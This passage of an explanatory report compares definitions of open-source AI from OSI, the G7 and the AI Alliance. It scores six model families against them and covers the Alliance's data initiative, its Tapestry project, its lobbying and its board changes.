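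O'Grady recommended a new name, perhaps "public AI", and cited a precedent. When some vendors wanted to add commercial protections to open source, the community told them to find their own term, and the vendors came up with "Fair Source".

OSI answers that companies and lawmakers were already using the phrase. Somebody had to say what qualifies for the AI Act's exemption, and OSI preferred to do it before regulators or Meta did. That was a good reason to act, but few developers had followed OSI's definition by mid-2026. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* calls adoption of OSAID "minimal". O'Grady looked at 40 prominent models with downloadable weights and found none that qualified as open-source AI under new criteria from the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The sample excluded OLMo and Pythia because O'Grady did not consider them competitive.

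The G7's digital ministers approved the new criteria in Paris on 29 May, as part of a non-binding text on AI openness (G7, 2026). The text sorts releases into four levels, and its rule for open-source AI is close to OSAID's but stricter on data. A developer must publish the full training data except "where sharing is legally or technically impossible", and must describe whatever is missing. The hospital would still qualify, but a company that merely preferred to keep its dataset private would not. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own. Its staff helped to draft the text over three months, using feedback on OSAID. The ministers' definition in effect includes a requirement that OSI had so far stated only in its FAQ.

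### OSI reconsiders

OSI then began a series of meetings to discuss its own definition again. It held the first in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026, following the All Things Open conference, and announced a second for 27 October in Barcelona. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invites people from companies, universities, governments and civil society to test ideas, find out where they agree and disagree, and contribute to "the future of the OSAID".

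The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. In 2024, OSI took feedback only in public, and the initials on the ballots showed how each volunteer had voted. OSI later concluded that this had disadvantaged some participants, and that the fast pace had left company representatives no time to get official positions approved. Private meetings may bring those companies back, but they are less likely to reassure the critics who suspected corporate influence and who found the flaw in the vote only because OSI had published the ballots.

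In a post on 10 November, the Open Source Initiative again said the salons were meant to discuss the definition's future. Version 1.0 was still in place at the start of December, with its data rule unchanged.

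## The AI Alliance's own definition and its position since 2025

At the Alliance's launch in 2023, IBM's Sriram Raghavan expected a working group to decide what "open" meant. The question was still unsettled in October 2024, when Anthony Annunziata, the IBM director who leads the Alliance, discussed on Hackaday's *FLOSS Weekly Episode 804* (2024) how hard it is to define open source for large models. OSI released its definition less than three weeks later.

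The AI Alliance gave its own answer in a statement called *Defining Open Source AI*. The statement is undated, but it cites a Meta post from March 2025, and its probable place among the dated posts on the Alliance's blog would put it in late April, about six months after OSAID.

### The baseline

The Alliance starts from the same four freedoms as OSI. It considers a model open source if a person with technical training can reasonably use, modify, study and share it. According to the Alliance, this typically takes four things:

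- the pre-trained weights;
- the source code of the architecture, which people need to run the model;
- a permissive licence;
- documentation, often in the form of a model card, a short summary of the model's technical facts.

The Alliance calls this list "a working definition" that it expects to refine. It puts training data, training code, data pipelines and intermediate copies of the weights under a separate heading, "open science". It encourages developers to release as much of this material as possible, but treats it as optional because people do not strictly need it to "use, adapt, modify, and share a model".

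The word "study" appears in the first list of freedoms but not the second. Training data matters most for that freedom. In the flat-price model, for example, the weight alone was not enough to find the typing error. Researchers learn a lot from weights alone, by testing a model's answers or examining its internal workings, but they learn much less about where its behaviour came from.

### The warning about narrow definitions

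The Alliance objects to any "monolithic" definition of open-source AI. It argues that a demanding standard may discourage developers from releasing their best models, and that the damage would be worst if regulators wrote it into law. A few large companies might then own all the most advanced technology.

In the statement, the Alliance cites a survey in which 47% of developers, some 14 million people, used open-source AI models, and Meta's count of a billion Llama downloads. These figures show that models released on loose terms are popular, but they are not a test of the prediction, because they would be just as high if a strict definition had no effect on releases. So far OSAID seems to have had little effect. Most developers have ignored it and kept publishing weights.

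A legal definition has more force because it can decide who gets an exemption. Even so, a developer outside the EU's exemption can publish the model but must write more documentation. Whether this deters developers depends on how much work the extra duties involve, which the Alliance does not estimate.

### The Alliance and OSAID

The Alliance seems never to have formally endorsed or rejected OSAID. Its statement does not name OSI or the definition. It calls the debate important, says it "needs time to play out", and applauds efforts to improve definitions in general.

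The Alliance's members took different sides on the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Initiative's list of endorsers includes Arun Gupta of Intel, which is a founding member of the Alliance, and Thom Vaughan of Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages. Common Crawl's technology chief sits on one of the Alliance's boards. Vaughan fully supported the definition, while Gupta welcomed it as a first version that industry could keep revising. IBM, Meta and the Alliance itself do not appear among the statements of support.

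Meta rejected the definition outright. It maintained that its models were open source and that "there is no single open-source AI definition", according to GZERO Media's *What is open-source AI anyway?*. The Alliance has a similar complaint about monolithic definitions and also counts Llama as open source.

### Six models and three standards

The Alliance names eight families of models as examples of its baseline. Licences can differ between versions of the same family. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, for instance, released Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0 but added an acceptable use policy to the licence for Falcon 3. The table therefore lists one version from each of six families. Its last column uses "permissive" in the software sense.

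| Model | Licence | OSD points 5 and 6 | OSAID | Alliance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | Fails both | Fails on the licence alone | Fails on the licence |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | Apache 2.0 | Passes | Fails: no full training code | Passes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | MIT | Passes | Fails: only part of the training code | Passes |
| StarCoder2 (BigCode) | BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Fails point 6 | Fails on the licence | Arguable |
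| Falcon 3 (Technology Innovation Institute) | TII Falcon-LLM License 2.0 | Fails point 6 | Fails on the licence, if nothing else | Arguable |
| OLMo, first version (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only OLMo passes all three tests. The real disagreement between the Alliance and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) is over Granite and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone may use for any purpose and for which the only obstacle is missing training material. RedMonk found that IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods but not the code. DeepSeek went further and released code for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its answers, but did not release the full pipeline. The OSI said in 2025 that both developers were gradually publishing more.

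StarCoder2's licence forbids a list of harmful uses. OSI's reviewers thought the model would probably pass under different legal terms, so its developers had released roughly what OSAID requires. An outsider can learn far more about how BigCode built StarCoder2 than about how DeepSeek built R1, although R1 has the freer licence. The Alliance doesn't say whether a licence can ban some uses and still be permissive, so it is unclear whether StarCoder2 and Falcon 3 meet its baseline.

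### Is Llama's licence permissive?

Llama is the Alliance's first example and the hardest to reconcile with the baseline. Meta calls its licence permissive, but few people outside Meta who write about licensing would agree. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the licence as restrictive. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, the organisation's Stefano Maffulli called Llama "a liability for any developer", partly because the licence gives Meta control over what others build.

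The Alliance could defend most of the conditions as practical, since the licence lets nearly every developer do nearly everything they want. That defence does not work for Llama 4's exclusion of people based in the EU. A software engineer in Lyon clearly has a technical background, but she has no right to use, modify, study or share Llama 4 on her own account, so for her the model fails the purpose of the baseline as well as its wording.

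The Alliance could fix this by dropping Llama from its examples, or by replacing "permissive" with a weaker word. Either change would leave the rest of the definition intact.

### One threshold or degrees of openness

The Alliance sets a single baseline, although it says it wants to avoid "one-size-fits-all solutions". A model without downloadable weights does not meet that baseline, however good its documentation. The Alliance disagrees with OSI largely about how high the baseline should be.

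OSI openly defends the idea of a threshold. Maffulli told an audience in Amsterdam in 2025 that open source is a "binary gate". Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have very different licences, but both count as open source because they meet the minimum. Maffulli has also argued that a definition is useful because it supplies criteria that people can score. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, said in the same article that the OSD worked because it set a floor rather than a ceiling.

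OSI's best argument is a legal one. A regulator who exempts open-source models has to decide whether each model qualifies. Even if the regulator starts from a scale with four levels, someone has to choose the level at which the exemption begins.

For a user, though, a yes-or-no answer can hide important differences that a scale would show. StarCoder2 and Llama 4 both fail OSAID, but a company that wants to know whether its programs were used to train a model can find out much more about StarCoder2 than about Llama 4.

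The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation supports, is such a scale. It sorts releases into three classes. *Open Source AI, To Foundation Models and Beyond*, by Patel, White and colleagues, calls them open models, open tooling and open science. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the highest adds the datasets and the code that processed them. The Alliance's baseline is near the bottom of this scale, and what the Alliance calls open science is close to the top class.

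The framework is stricter than the Alliance about licences. In a conference talk, Matt White, its lead author, distinguished completeness (how many components a developer releases) from openness (whether people may use those components freely). The three classes measure completeness, but a component counts only if its licence is open, so the framework classes BLOOM as merely "source-available". By the same reasoning, Llama would not reach even the lowest class. The case for degrees is therefore a good reason to accept models with missing parts, as the Alliance does with Granite, but not to accept restrictive licences.

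The Linux Foundation has also drafted a licence, OpenMDW, to go with the framework. According to LexBlog, it covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together, and does not oblige the developer to release all of them. A developer who uses it can avoid the legal uncertainty of applying a software licence to weights, and would meet the Alliance's licence condition without any dispute over whether the licence is "permissive".

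*A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026 by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, goes further in treating openness as a matter of degree. In it, Mozilla's Mark Surman presents a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. Users of the framework judge data, code, weights and documentation separately, and describe the mix instead of giving it one label. The framework prescribes no correct level of openness. It also treats safety as a property of the whole system around a model, including its safeguards and the setting where people use it, so assessing the weights alone is not enough.

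Mozilla does not see this as a rejection of OSI's approach. When OSAID came out, Mozilla welcomed it as a binary definition that offered precision to developers and regulators, and described it as one of several approaches. A Mozilla staff member has endorsed OSAID.

The G7 ministers combined the two ideas in May 2026. They stated that openness "is not binary" and asked anyone who calls a model open to specify which components are available. But they reserved "open source" for the top two of their four levels, both of which require training code. A model that meets the Alliance's baseline would usually fall on the third level, "Open Weights AI", which requires weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence. Llama belongs on the fourth, "Weights Available AI", because of its restrictions.

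Of the 40 downloadable models that RedMonk's Stephen O'Grady examined, half were on the third level and half on the fourth. The Alliance would exclude about 20 of them if it applied its licence condition strictly, but might exclude almost none if it read the condition loosely enough to admit Llama.

### The Open Trusted Data Initiative

The Alliance has put more effort into training data than its definition suggests. In February 2025 it launched a project to build a catalogue of datasets with clear licences, documented origins and controlled processing (AI Alliance, *Open Trusted Data Initiative Launched at the AI Action Summit, Paris*). Developers can use the datasets to train and fine-tune models, or as reference documents for a finished model.

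The AI Alliance published a draft specification for these datasets on 30 April 2025, at about the time of its statement on open source. In August it added datasets from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The initiative helps with the shortage of data that developers may legally share, a problem that both OSI and its critics recognise. A developer who trains only on such datasets can publish all the training data and satisfy even the strictest critics of OSAID. Under the Alliance's baseline, the same developer could instead keep the list of datasets secret and still call the model open source.

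### Project Tapestry

The Alliance's largest current project is Tapestry, a platform on which organisations in different countries can develop models together. Its aim is "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country can control and adapt to its own languages and culture without depending on a foreign supplier. The Alliance launched Tapestry on 16 April 2026 with Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. LeCun had by then left Meta and co-founded a start-up, AMI Labs.

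BharatGen, an Indian developer of language models, committed in June to lead India's part in the project. Tapestry reached its first technical milestone on 1 September, and the AI Alliance announced wider collaboration with Vietnam and India a few weeks later. In November, BharatGen, IBM and the Indian company NxtGen published a reference design for a sovereign system. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen said that such a system should be "a glass box" and that keeping it inside a country's borders is not enough.

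Tapestry's training data partly determines how transparent its models can be. In a July webinar, the AI Alliance said the project would use protected datasets as well as fully open ones. OpenMined, a privacy organisation and Alliance member, works on federated learning, which is one way to train on protected data.

As in the hospital example, suppose a national archive lets Tapestry train on newspapers it may not republish. The resulting model could meet the Alliance's baseline even if Tapestry released no information about the newspapers. To meet OSAID, Tapestry would have to release its training code and describe the newspapers in detail. The G7's definition of open-source AI would also require it to publish all the data it legally and technically could. People who think open source requires the full dataset would still not consider the model open source.

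The Alliance's trade association advertises a 2026 campaign to build "a fully open source sovereign AI foundation". The Alliance's own definition sets no data requirements for "fully open source" AI, but readers who know the term from OSI or the G7 will expect at least a detailed description of the data.

### Two non-profits and a lobbying programme

The Alliance had no legal entity of its own until June 2025, when it announced that it had incorporated as two American non-profits (AI Alliance, 2025). One is a research and education body under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the section for charities. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) that handles advocacy, policy and industry standards. The Alliance had more than 180 member organisations at the time and over 200 by mid-2026. In November 2026 the charity's application for recognition by the US tax authority was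 still pending.

The Alliance had been active in policy well before it formed the association. In September 2024 it argued for a veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed the bill days later. In May 2025 it published comments to American and Japanese authorities. The association has also sent New York's legislative leaders a letter opposing the RAISE Act, another safety bill for large developers, which the AI Alliance said would in effect block the release of frontier open-source models in the state. New York adopted the law anyway, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

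The AI Alliance Association now plans a larger effort through 2026 and 2027, funded by its members' dues. It will consist of a public campaign, explanatory publications, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed AI policy framework modelled on the US government's 1990s framework for online commerce. The association states that part of the dues will go to lobbying. It warns prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", and that regulation could block open-source models.

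Members who pay more have more influence. Top-tier members get a seat on the committee that steers policy, and second-tier members can vote for the committee. Start-ups and small companies get basic benefits, such as access to working groups and events.

How broadly the Alliance defines "open source" affects what it is lobbying for. If a legislature exempted "open source" models from a safety law and used the Alliance's list of examples as a guide, Llama 4 would be exempt. If it used OSAID instead, OLMo would be exempt, but Llama 4, Granite and DeepSeek-R1 would have to comply.

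### Meta's place in the Alliance

According to the June 2025 announcement, the boards of both non-profits would have two founding co-chairs, Annunziata of IBM and an unnamed representative of Meta. In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed the holder of Meta's seat on each board as "to be announced".

By August, the AI Alliance no longer listed Meta on either board. ETH Zurich, which had also had an unfilled seat on the charity's board, was no longer listed there, and ServiceNow was no longer listed on the association's board. Annunziata chaired the charity's board, which now included LeCun, and was the only person named on the association's.

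The Alliance gives no reason for these changes, and they do not show that Meta has left. In July, the association's website still listed Meta second among its members, after IBM.
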